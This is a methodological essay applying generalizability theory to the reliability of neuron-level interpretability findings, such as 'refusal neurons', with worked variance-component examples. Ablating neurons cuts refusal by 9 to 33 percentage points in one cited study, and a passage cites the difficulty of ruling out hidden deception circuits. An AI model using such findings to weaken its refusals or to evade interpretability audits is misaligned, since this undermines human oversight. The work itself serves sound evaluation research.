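# How reliable neuron-level interpretability findings are under paraphrase and resampling

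## What a neuron-level finding is and how it is produced

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and its uses for AI safety. Neurons are among the smallest parts of a network that a researcher can measure, and researchers who study large language models in this field often claim that a small set of neurons is responsible for some behaviour, such as recalling a fact or refusing a harmful request. For example, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, or produce something plausible but false.

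Neuron-level findings are attractive for safety work because an auditor could monitor a specific set of neurons and a developer could edit it. But the set comes from a long procedure with many settings. Few studies establish whether the result is reliable, meaning that a second run with reworded prompts or newly sampled inputs would identify the same neurons.

### The units

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). A transformer, the design used in most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

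The MLP block widens the vector, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it again. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied models whose MLP blocks compute

MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where x is the incoming vector, the three W's are matrices of learned weights, σ is the nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A neuron is one entry of the wide vector inside the outer brackets. Its activation is the value of that entry at one token. W_down holds a fixed vector for each neuron, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A neuron with zero activation therefore adds nothing at that token. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons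 each, or 348,160 in all.

Some researchers count differently. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the gate and up values as separate neurons and include attention outputs, which gives about a million candidates per model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about 100 times fewer units to account for a grammatical task when they used the activations inside the MLP block instead of the block's outputs. A figure such as "0.01% of neurons" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as a neuron.

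An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another's input through the residual stream. A circuit is a subgraph of components and edges that, according to the researcher, carries out a task. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that expresses a vector of activations as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature. Researchers turned to features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. But retraining the autoencoder can produce a different dictionary, so features can vary even when the trained model's neurons stay the same.

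### Prompts and activations

A neuron-level finding might be that 50 of a chat model's roughly 350,000 neurons drive refusal. Li and colleagues reported a similar result after searching ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They found between 48 and 130 neurons per model that drive refusal of harmful text requests.

The team begins by choosing some prompts that lead to refusal and some that do not. Li and colleagues took 900 harmful requests from three public collections and 900 harmless instructions from a fourth. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of 17 stock phrases such as "I cannot", and had GPT-4o, another language model, check the responses that contained none. They kept only the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless instructions that it answered. Because harm and refusal always occur together in the remaining prompts,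 the activations alone cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to harm from one that helps cause refusal. Another team could reasonably choose different collections, phrases or judges.

Next the team runs the model on every prompt and records the activations. A neuron has an activation at each token, so the team has to choose which tokens to use. Li and colleagues read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Chen and colleagues used every token of the generated response. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used a model that fills in blanks and read the activation at the blank. Each choice suits its task, but for refusal it is unclear whether the decision happens before the first word of the answer or during the answer.

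### Scoring a neuron

The team now needs an attribution score, a number that measures how much a neuron contributes to refusal. Researchers commonly use four families of methods to compute it.

Activation contrast compares a neuron's activation under two conditions. Li and colleagues use a standardized difference, Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation on refused prompts − mean activation on answered prompts) / pooled standard deviation

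A neuron that averages 2.0 on refused prompts and 0.5 on answered ones, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.75, has a standardized difference of 2. Chen and colleagues compared two models instead of two sets of prompts. They ran the same text through a model before and after safety training and took the root mean square difference in each neuron's activation. Contrast takes little compute, but it yields only a correlation. A neuron may activate because the request mentions weapons, yet have no influence on the answer.

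In sparse probing, the researcher fits a classifier that predicts the behaviour from all the activations at once, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty). The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with non-zero weights form the selected set, so scoring and selection happen in one step. The researcher also sets the strength of the penalty, which affects how many neurons are selected. The method's weakness is that when two neurons rise and fall together, either is about equally useful to the classifier, and the penalty tends to keep one of them arbitrarily. Cavus and colleagues point out that the classifier can therefore predict well even though the selected neurons are replaceable.

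Integrated gradients start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes slightly. A gradient at one point can mislead, because the output may be flat there even though the neuron matters a great deal over a wider range. The remedy is to add up gradients along a path. Dai and colleagues raise a neuron from 0 to its actual activation a and compute

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

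where P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that activation and P′ is its gradient. In the running example P would be the probability that the response opens with a refusal. For one neuron moved alone, the integral works out to P(a) − P(0), the whole change in the output as the neuron goes from silent to its actual value. To save computation, many studies move whole inputs along the path and score all units together, and the score is then an approximation. The researcher must also choose the number of steps (20 for Dai and colleagues, 10 for Arora and colleagues) and the starting point, which may be zero or the activation on a contrasting prompt.

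Ablation and activation patching measure the effect directly. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, runs it again with the neuron's activation replaced, and takes the difference in output. In ablation the replacement is a constant, usually zero or an average. In patching it comes from another run, for instance on a harmless version of the same request. Of the four methods, this one gives the strongest causal evidence but requires the most compute. Testing 350,000 neurons on 250 prompts would take 87.5 million extra runs. Li and colleagues therefore screened their million candidates with a probe, which left about 2,000 per model, and patched only those. The choice of replacement value also matters. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, note that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component, and many neurons may seldom take that value in normal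 operation.

### From scores to a set

Except in sparse probing, the team now has a score for each neuron on each prompt, and it has to combine them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe this step as a problem of estimation. Write S(n, x) for the score of neuron n on input x. The quantity of interest is the expected score over all inputs that show the behaviour,

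μ(n) = E[S(n, x)]

and the researcher estimates it by the mean over the prompts at hand. The more a neuron's score varies from prompt to prompt, and the fewer the prompts, the larger the error in that mean. Some researchers use a median instead. Li and Subramani do not average at all: they select the highest-scoring units separately for each input and keep those that appear in a fixed share of the inputs.

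Then comes the cut, where practice varies most.

| Work | Behaviour | Rule | Neurons selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Recalling a fact | Score above 0.2 times the maximum, on a sufficient share of the prompts for that fact | 4.13 per fact, on average |
| Chen and colleagues | Safe responses | The 20,000 highest scores | 2.9% to 5.7% of the model |
| Li and colleagues | Refusing harmful text | More than 3 standard deviations from the layer's mean, then a significant effect under patching | 48 to 130 per model |
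| Cavus and colleagues | Hallucination | Non-zero weight in a sparse probe | 2 to 9 per model and dataset |

The number of neurons in a set depends on the selection rule as well as the model. Dai and colleagues adjusted their rule until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five, so their average of 4.13 partly reflects that target range. Chen and colleagues stopped at 20,000 neurons because changing about that many recovered over 90% of the effect of safety training.

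A cutoff also turns a continuous score into a yes or no. If the 50th neuron in the running example has a mean score of 0.212 and the 51st has 0.211, changing a handful of prompts is enough to swap their ranks. With 350,000 candidates, many may be that close to the cutoff.

Finally, the team tests the set by changing the neurons' activations. When Li and colleagues fixed the neurons they had selected at their average activation for harmless prompts, refusal fell by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out prompts from the same collections, and by 2 to 21 points on prompts from another collection. Such a test needs a comparison, since disturbing any part of a network may change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues intervened on randomly chosen neurons, matching the number in each layer, and found no effect. A random set is a fairly weak comparison, however, because it doesn't show whether a different,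 carefully chosen set of fifty neurons would have worked just as well.

The search can also stop too early and miss neurons. When researchers silence a neuron, others often take over its function. Li and colleagues therefore silenced the neurons they had found and searched again, for three rounds in total. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set, and a fourth might have found more.

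### Four kinds of finding

"Fifty neurons drive refusal" is a claim about which neurons belong to a set. The same pipeline can support other kinds of claims, which may not be equally reliable.

The most basic neuron-level finding is a single neuron's score. For example, ablating neuron 812 in layer 20 might lower the probability of refusal by 0.03. A finding can also be a set of neurons selected by applying a cutoff to these scores. Two runs can produce similar scores but different sets, because small differences near the cutoff can change which neurons are selected. Conversely, if fifty neurons score far above all the others, even rough scores will pick them out every time.

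Another kind of result is a verbal description of the neuron, such as "responds to requests for weapons". A person or another language model typically writes it after looking at the texts that activate the neuron most, and researchers may then score how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new text. The description depends on which texts the researcher searched and on who or what wrote it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in the scores of automatically written descriptions to choices in the pipeline.

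The hardest claim to establish is that no unit of some kind exists. Li and colleagues repeated their search with harmful images instead of harmful text and found between zero and nine neurons per model. It found none in two models. One of these refused only 5.7% of the image prompts, so there was hardly any behaviour to locate. The other refused more than 90%, so its result is much better evidence that no single neuron matters greatly. Even for that model, Li and colleagues conclude only that the mechanism is not concentrated in a few neurons, and they say explicitly that this does not mean it is absent. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2025) raises the same difficulty for deception: a researcher who finds no deception circuit may have missed it, and nobody knows how much of a model one must understand to rule that out.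 Repeating an insensitive search adds very little evidence, because it can return nothing every time.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated under conditions that should not matter, and validity is how well it captures what it is supposed to capture. Barez and colleagues make this distinction in their framework for evaluating interpretability claims, which lists stability across seeds, settings and paraphrases separately from causal validity.

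A finding about "refusal neurons" can be reliable without being valid. Ablating these neurons might remove the model's decision to refuse, or only its tendency to write "I cannot". To check this, Li and colleagues divided the drop in refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, by the drop in stock refusal phrases. The ratio ranged from 0.09 in one model to 1.88 in another. Near the bottom of that range, the model mostly lost its usual wording and kept declining in other words. In such a model, a pipeline could return the same fifty neurons every time even though they control only the phrasing of refusals.

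Low reliability narrows what one can claim from a finding without making it worthless. If two equally good samples of prompts produce largely different sets of neurons, both sets may still predict refusal and reduce it when ablated, but one can no longer claim that refusal happens in these particular fifty neurons. Cavus and colleagues distinguish detection from localization in this way and ask for separate evidence for each. Méloux and colleagues point out that the usual tests of a circuit assess whether it reproduces the model's behaviour, not whether the procedure would find the same circuit again.

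Much of the published evidence on stability concerns units other than neurons, including edges in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues and weights or learned features in other work. This evidence applies to neurons only as far as the selection steps are the same. Méloux and colleagues argue that averaging over a finite dataset and then applying a threshold will magnify small fluctuations whatever method produced the scores, and studies of neurons commonly do both. The figures do not transfer from one kind of unit to another. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of units on each of 1,000 inputs per task and kept those that recurred in at least half of the inputs. The recurring units made up a median of 88.6% of each input's selection when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were neurons, in the same models and with the same scoring method. Both percentages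 describe single inputs, and a score averaged over a thousand inputs can be far steadier than the score on any one of them.

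## Generalizability theory applied to neuron scores

When a team repeats a neuron-level analysis under changed conditions, the new scores will differ somewhat from the first. To judge whether the difference matters, the team has to compare it with the differences between neurons and find out which changed conditions caused it. Psychologists met the same problem in examinations, where a pupil's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as the pupil. The statistics they developed apply to neurons with few changes.

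### From one error term to several

Classical test theory, which grew out of Charles Spearman's work in 1904, splits an observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score, the average a person would obtain over endless independent repetitions of the test. E is the error on this occasion. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the two variances add, and

reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

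If a test has a reliability of 0.80, 80% of the variance in its scores comes from real differences between people. Nobody can observe a person's true score, T, but two equivalent versions of a test share the same true scores and have independent errors, so the correlation between the versions equals the reliability.

Averaging reduces error. The mean of k equivalent measurements has an error variance of var(E)/k, and from this follows the Spearman-Brown formula:

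reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of a single measurement. With r = 0.40, ten measurements give 4 / 4.6, or 0.87. The formula holds only if repetition averages out all of the error. If the same examiner marks all ten papers, that examiner's habits affect every mark and the average retains them.

In *Theory of Generalizability*, Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) dropped the idea of a single true score. They started from a universe of observations, meaning all those an investigator would accept as equally good for the purpose. A person's universe score is their average over that set, and reliability is how accurately one can generalize to it from the observations actually made. The observations need not be equivalent to each other, as long as they are drawn at random. Most researchers date the theory from a 1972 monograph the three wrote with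 Nanda, though Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, trace the work behind it mainly to the 1960s.

Generalizability theory lets an investigator measure several sources of error in one analysis. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, give the example of a study of psychiatric impairment after a disaster. Two interviewers each questioned 20 survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. Inconsistency between interviewers over particular survivors had almost as much, 1.82, while inconsistency between raters had only 0.27. Adding interviewers would therefore improve the scores more than adding raters, which a single error term would not have shown.

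### The model for neuron scores

When generalizability theory is applied to neuron scores, the neuron corresponds to the person being tested, and the analysis settings correspond to the questions and examiners.

| Term | In an examination | In a neuron study |
|---|---|---|
| Object of measurement | Pupil | Neuron |
| Facets | Questions, examiners, occasions | Wordings, input samples, seeds, attribution methods |
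| Universe score | Average mark over all acceptable questions and examiners | Average attribution score over all acceptable wordings, samples, seeds and methods |
| Interaction of object and facet | Some pupils do better on some questions | Some neurons score higher under some wordings |

Take the team that wants to know which of a chat model's 350,000 neurons drive refusal, and suppose that it studies two facets. A sample is a set of 200 harmful topics from a large pool. A wording is a sentence pattern into which each topic goes, such as "How do I ...?" or "Write instructions for ...". The team puts every sample into every wording, and for each combination it computes each neuron's mean attribution score over the 200 prompts. The score of neuron n under wording w on sample s is then

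X(n,w,s) = μ + ν(n) + ν(w) + ν(s) + ν(nw) + ν(ns) + ν(ws) + ν(nws)

The overall mean is μ, and ν(n) is neuron n's own average minus μ. Their sum is the neuron's universe score. This is the expected score that Méloux and colleagues set out to estimate over inputs, except that it also averages over wordings.

The terms ν(w) and ν(s) shift all neurons together. For example, a blunt wording that provokes firm refusals might raise every score a little. The interaction ν(nw) is more troublesome because it changes the order of the neurons. A neuron that responds to commands might score high under "Write instructions for ..." and low under "How do I ...?". Similarly, ν(ns) would be large for a neuron that responds to weapons if some samples happen to contain many weapons and others few. The term ν(ws) covers wordings that suit some samples better than others. The residual ν(nws) combines the interaction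 of all three with any remaining error. Rerunning identical prompts through the same model gives almost the same scores, so the residual is mostly interaction.

If the terms are independent, the variance of a single score is the sum of their variances:

σ²(X) = σ²(n) + σ²(w) + σ²(s) + σ²(nw) + σ²(ns) + σ²(ws) + σ²(nws)

Each of these is a variance component. Only σ²(n) reflects lasting differences between neurons.

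A team can add seeds and attribution methods as further facets, but going to four facets raises the number of variance components from 7 to 31. Scores from different methods also need to be put on a common scale first, since a standardized difference in activation and a drop in refusal probability are in different units. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), points out that treating the method as a facet makes reliability harder to distinguish from validity. Agreement between very different ways of measuring something is ordinarily evidence of validity.

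The team also has to decide which wordings count as acceptable, and no statistic can settle that. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade learners' English, warns that paraphrases which change the grading criteria inflate the error, while near-identical ones hide it. In a study of refusal, for example, adding "I am a locksmith" to a request about picking locks arguably changes how harmful the request is, so the measurement may be sound even if different neurons then score high.

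### Two coefficients

To select the fifty highest-scoring neurons, the team needs only their order, so shifts that affect all neurons equally do no harm. If it averages over k_w wordings and k_s samples, the error that remains in the order has the variance

σ²(δ) = σ²(nw)/k_w + σ²(ns)/k_s + σ²(nws)/(k_w × k_s)

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance due to real differences between neurons when only this relative error counts:

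Eρ² = σ²(n) / (σ²(n) + σ²(δ))

Other decisions depend on the level of the score. A team might keep every neuron whose ablation lowers the probability of refusal by at least 0.03, or compare a neuron's score with one that another team obtained from different prompts. A wording that raises all scores now causes mistakes, and the error variance is

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(w)/k_w + σ²(s)/k_s + σ²(ws)/(k_w × k_s)

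The dependability coefficient uses this larger error:

Φ = σ²(n) / (σ²(n) + σ²(Δ))

The dependability coefficient can never exceed the generalizability coefficient. Li and colleagues classify a neuron as a refusal neuron if its score is more than three standard deviations from the layer's mean. This rule is relative, because adding a constant to every score leaves the selection unchanged, so the generalizability coefficient suits it.

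### An invented example

In this invented example, σ²(n) is 0.40, σ²(nw) is 0.25, σ²(ns) is 0.10 and σ²(nws) is 0.25. The four components add up to 1, so the generalizability coefficient with one wording and one sample is 0.40.

Once a team has estimated the components, it can project the coefficient for designs it has not yet run. Psychometricians call the estimation a generalizability study (G-study) and the projection a decision study (D-study). For five wordings and four samples, the relative error variance is 0.25/5 + 0.10/4 + 0.25/20 = 0.0875, and the coefficient is 0.40/0.4875, or 0.82.

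| Wordings | Samples | Scoring runs | Relative error variance | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.285 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.088 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 0.043 | 0.90 |

The Spearman-Brown estimate of 0.87 for ten repetitions would be correct if each repetition used a new wording and a new sample. With ten samples in a single wording, the coefficient is only 0.58, because adding samples does not reduce the neuron-by-wording variance of 0.25. Even with unlimited samples, the coefficient could not exceed 0.40/0.65, or 0.62.

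The projection also shows how to divide a fixed number of runs between wordings and samples. Twenty runs give a reliability of 0.60 with one wording and twenty samples, 0.76 with twenty wordings and one sample, and 0.82 with five wordings and four samples. The best ratio of wordings to samples equals the ratio of their interaction components, here 0.25 to 0.10. Seven wordings and three samples come close to that ratio and give 0.83 with 21 runs.

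Calculating dependability in this example requires three more variance components. With invented values of 0.10 for wordings, 0.04 for samples and 0.01 for their interaction, the dependability coefficient is 0.35 for one wording and one sample, and 0.77 for five wordings and four samples.

The coefficient of 0.82 describes the neurons as a group. For a single neuron, the standard error of the relative score is the square root of 0.0875, or about 0.30, so a 95% interval extends about 0.58 on either side. That is nearly as large as the standard deviation of the universe scores, which is 0.63. If the scores were measured again, neurons far out in the tail would probably stay there, but the fiftieth and the two-hundredth might easily change places. Brennan recommends reporting standard errors alongside coefficients, and the standard error is more informative for claims about particular neurons.

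### The hidden-facet error

Suppose now that the team uses one wording throughout. It averages the scores over ten samples, repeats the exercise with ten new samples, and correlates the two sets of averages across neurons. Because the wording never changes, each neuron's reaction to it appears in both sets and looks like a lasting property of the neuron. The expected correlation is

(0.40 + 0.25) / (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.10/10 + 0.25/10) = 0.65 / 0.685 = 0.95

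The team would report a reliability of about 0.95, although the scores' generalizability over wordings is 0.58. The team's arithmetic is correct, but 0.95 measures only how well the scores would generalize to new topics in the same sentence pattern. The wording is a hidden facet, which is a condition that could have been different but that the study kept constant without accounting for it.

The discrepancy widens as more samples are collected, with the reported figure approaching 1.00 and the generalizability over wordings approaching 0.62. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in evaluations that use one language model to judge the output of others. Confidence intervals that ignored the choice of judge and prompt contained the right value less often as the number of test items grew, because adding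 items doesn't average out a single judge's bias.

Brennan describes how examiners in school testing long mistook agreement between raters for proof of reliability. In a Californian science assessment, three raters scored each pupil on five practical tasks. The variance was 0.298 for pupils, 0.493 for the pupil-task interaction, zero for the pupil-rater interaction, and 0.148 for the residual. With these variances, two raters marking the same single task would agree with a coefficient of 0.84, but the generalizability of one rater's mark on one task to other tasks and raters is 0.32. The raters had good scoring rules and hardly differed, but pupils' relative performance varied between tasks, so a pupil who could sort leaves might fail at testing rocks.

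Kishore's tutorial uses simulated data, so the right answer is known. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had a median agreement of 0.93, while the coefficient over prompts and models was 0.74. Averaging five runs instead of one raised the coefficient only to 0.78.

A researcher can also hold a facet constant openly. If a company will only ever use a monitor with five particular prompt templates, no other wordings matter, so the wording facet is fixed and the average neuron-by-wording effect across the five templates counts as signal. In the invented example, with four samples, this raises the coefficient from 0.82 to (0.40 + 0.05) / 0.4875, or 0.92. The higher coefficient is valid for claims limited to those five templates.

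A facet is random if the researcher wants to generalize beyond the levels tested. Strictly, treating paraphrase as random requires drawing wordings at random from a list of possible ones, and no such list exists. The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that test items are nearly always chosen by experts and so cannot count as random. Shavelson and Webb reply, using Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability, that a facet may count as random if the researcher would have been equally content with other levels. A team could plausibly defend this assumption for paraphrases. It is harder to defend for attribution methods, because there are few of them and researchers choose them for their particular strengths. Messing treats the judge models as fixed for a similar reason.

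### Designing the study and estimating the components

The invented example used a crossed design, in which every neuron has a score for every combination of wording and sample. Most attribution methods score all neurons on the same prompts, so it is easy to cross neurons with the other facets. Crossing wordings with samples takes planning, because the team must write prompts on the same topics in each wording.

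If the team instead draws new topics for each wording, the samples are nested within wordings, and the team can no longer separate the neuron-by-sample component from the residual. Once the components are known, though, nesting gives a more reliable score for the same number of runs. Five wordings with four new samples each use twenty samples instead of four, so the relative error variance falls to 0.25/5 + (0.10 + 0.25)/20 = 0.0675 and the coefficient rises from 0.82 to 0.86. This is why *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) mostly recommends crossed designs for estimating components, while people who later use the measurement often prefer nested ones.

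Testing neurons on another team's dataset is less useful because it usually changes the wording and the topics at once, and a team cannot tell from one comparison which change mattered. Retraining the model is also less useful because neuron 812 in layer 20 of the retrained model has no particular relation to neuron 812 in the original. Neurons are therefore nested within training runs, and the crossed model does not apply to them directly.

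The traditional way to estimate the components is analysis of variance (ANOVA). It computes a mean square for each effect, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, and sets it equal to the value that the model predicts. For five wordings and four samples, the invented components would give these values:

| Effect | Expected mean square | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | σ²(nws) + 4σ²(nw) + 5σ²(ns) + 20σ²(n) | 9.75 |
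| Neuron by wording | σ²(nws) + 4σ²(nw) | 1.25 |
| Neuron by sample | σ²(nws) + 5σ²(ns) | 0.75 |
| Residual | σ²(nws) | 0.25 |

The team calculates the components from the bottom row up. The neuron-by-wording component is (1.25 − 0.25)/4 = 0.25, and the neuron-by-sample component is (0.75 − 0.25)/5 = 0.10. The neuron component is (9.75 − 1.25 − 0.75 + 0.25)/20 = 0.40.

The modern alternative to ANOVA is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the components that make the observed scores most probable. In a balanced design, with equal numbers in every cell, the two methods normally agree, and in Kishore's simulation they agreed to three decimals. REML also copes with missing cells, which ANOVA handles badly. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no component changed by more than 0.001. Neuron studies can also lose data, for instance if a model refuses some requests under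 one wording but answers them under another, and the team keeps only the refusals. Those losses are not random, and REML does not correct for that by itself.

### Where the model strains

A reliability coefficient depends on how widely the measured objects vary. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72%. A standard reliability coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the graded answers became more varied in quality. In a neuron study, the spread depends on which neurons the team includes. If the team keeps only a shortlist of strong candidates and the variance between neurons, σ²(n), falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the errors stay the same, the coefficient for five wordings and four samples drops from 0.82 to 0.53. The coefficient can therefore be high over all 350,000 neurons even if the scores distinguish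 poorly among the few hundred from which the team chooses.

Attribution scores also have heavy tails, so a few units with very large scores dominate the variance. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored the attention heads of several small reasoning models by how much removing each one hurt the prediction of the final answer. In two of the models, a single head accounted for 97% and more than 99% of the total importance, respectively. Each model's top head was the same in all five redraws of the data, but the order of the other heads was close to arbitrary. A variance-based coefficient for such scores would be nearly 1, almost entirely because of one head. Replacing scores with ranks removes this dominance, but a rank correlation over 350,000 neurons mostly reflects the order of neurons that do nothing. A team with heavy-tailed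 scores should at least recompute the coefficient without the top few neurons.

Another assumption is that neurons react to a new wording independently of each other. In practice many neurons rise and fall together, so 350,000 neurons provide far fewer than 350,000 independent pieces of evidence about how much wording matters. Formulas that assume independence will give confidence intervals that are too narrow. Resampling whole wordings and whole samples, keeping the scores of all neurons for each, avoids the assumption if there are enough of both.

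The effects of single neurons do not necessarily add up to the effect of the group. Mishra ablated groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's effect with the sum of its members' individual effects. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, but the effect of ablating the whole group was positive for 90% of them. A coefficient for individual neurons therefore cannot be applied to the group they form. Group effects were also much more reliable, with a rank correlation between two halves of the data of 0.78, compared with 0.059 for single neurons.

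If one treats 0.059 as a reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that a score would need about 64 times as much data as one half contains to reach 0.80. That estimate is optimistic because the median effect of a single neuron in Mishra's measurements was smaller than the rounding error, and more data will not help much with an effect that the computation cannot resolve. Measuring groups of neurons may be the only way to get a usable score in this situation, but that score would not identify individual neurons.

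Studies usually have few levels per facet. Shavelson and Webb, who call the estimation of variance components the theory's "Achilles heel", cite simulations in which stable estimates of a facet's own variance required at least eight levels. In Kishore's example, four prompts gave a component of 0.053 for differences in severity between prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The component for differences in how the prompts ranked the responses was similar, at 0.052, but its interval was only 0.041 to 0.068 because 120 responses contributed to it. A neuron study would show the same contrast, so with few wordings the dependability coefficient would be less precise than the generalizability coefficient. Even the narrow interval is valid only if the neurons are independent and the wordings are typical. Results from three mild paraphrases reveal little about a fourth that is worded quite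 differently. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases that experts have checked for equivalence.

ANOVA estimates of variance can be negative, although a variance cannot. The neuron component in the example came from subtracting some mean squares from others, so if the true value is near zero, chance can make the estimate negative. Negative coefficients occur in interpretability too, such as in the scores of automatically written feature descriptions in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. A simple remedy, suggested in the 1972 monograph, is to replace a negative estimate with zero and use the zero in later calculations, but this introduces bias. Bayesian methods and most REML software keep the estimates at zero or above from the start. A clearly negative value may also mean that the model is wrong, so a team should report it before replacing it.

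### Use in machine-learning evaluation

Researchers have so far applied generalizability theory mainly to model outputs. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) treated test sentences as the objects of measurement and training settings as facets. They used mixed models instead of classical ANOVA to compute the share of variance in performance scores that came from the sentences.

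Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, studied a single facet. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases nested within about 1,000 reasoning problems, and split the variance in correctness into between-problem and within-problem parts. The between-problem part divided by the total is an intraclass correlation. They also used this split to derive a more intuitive measure, the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong.

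Later studies crossed several facets. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate classroom transcripts on seven aspects of teaching under several prompting strategies, and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so most of it would persist after switching models. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, crossed 300 examination candidates with two writing tasks and 24 versions of an automatic essay scorer, and found a dependability coefficient of about 0.76. When Gui grouped the essays by how predictable their vocabulary was, essay-level dependability fell from 0.88 in the most predictable group to 0.84 in the least predictable. A similar check for neurons would compute the coefficient separately for each layer, since a single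 figure for the whole model could average over reliable and unreliable layers.

Messing used the projections to plan a safety benchmark. Differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, and the interaction between judges and items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design with eight repetitions cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only a further 5%.

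Messing's small share for wording does not show that neuron scores are reliable, because it describes an average over many items, in which opposite effects cancel. A neuron ranking depends on how wordings interact with individual neurons, and that interaction component could be large even if the model's average behaviour hardly changes. For example, a model might refuse equally often under two wordings but rely on partly different neurons each time.

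### The missing study of neurons

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a fully crossed study of neuron attribution, in which the same neurons are scored under every combination of several wordings, samples, seeds and methods. We therefore have no measured variance components to compare with those in the invented example, and we don't know whether wording contributes more variance than sampling in practice, as it does there.

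Published studies typically vary one condition at a time. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compares attribution methods on a fixed set of prompts. Two rankings of the neurons in Pythia-1B, a small open model, shared 44 of their top 50. This is good agreement between methods, but it doesn't show whether either ranking would hold for new sentences. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that learns attributions by training and reports results for three random seeds. The average performance score was 2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.038 across seeds. In the least stable case, Llama on a set of hard science questions, the standard deviation was 0.43 around a mean of 2.50. These figures measure how well the selected components perform, so they don't show whether each seed selects the same components.

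Two other works come closer. Méloux and colleagues analyse the variance of circuit discovery, with edges as the units. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses REML to estimate variance components for four choices in the pipeline that describes features, but the researchers varied these choices separately, so they could not estimate how they interact.

The compute needed for a crossed study depends mainly on the attribution method. Five wordings and four samples of 200 topics make 4,000 prompts. Integrated gradients with ten steps would need about 40,000 gradient computations to score every neuron, which is modest for a small model. Patching every neuron would take 1.4 billion runs. Screening first to select 2,000 neurons would reduce that to 8 million, but the coefficient would then apply only to those neurons.

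## Turning reported overlaps into reliability coefficients

Few studies of neurons or circuits report a reliability coefficient. Most report how much the selected sets overlap, usually as a Jaccard index J, the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. For two sets of equal size, J converts exactly into an intraclass correlation (ICC), the simplest reliability coefficient. The conversion is short, but it is harder to know which published overlaps it fits.

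### From Jaccard index to intraclass correlation

Suppose that two runs each select k neurons from a pool of N, and that m neurons appear in both sets. Write p = k/N for the share of the pool that each run selects, and D = m/k for the shared fraction. The union contains 2k − m neurons, so

J = m / (2k − m) = D / (2 − D)

and, solving for D,

D = 2J / (1 + J)

If two runs of the refusal study each select 50 neurons and have 40 in common, D is 0.80 and J is 40/60, or 0.67. The Jaccard index is lower because the union includes the ten unshared neurons from each run.

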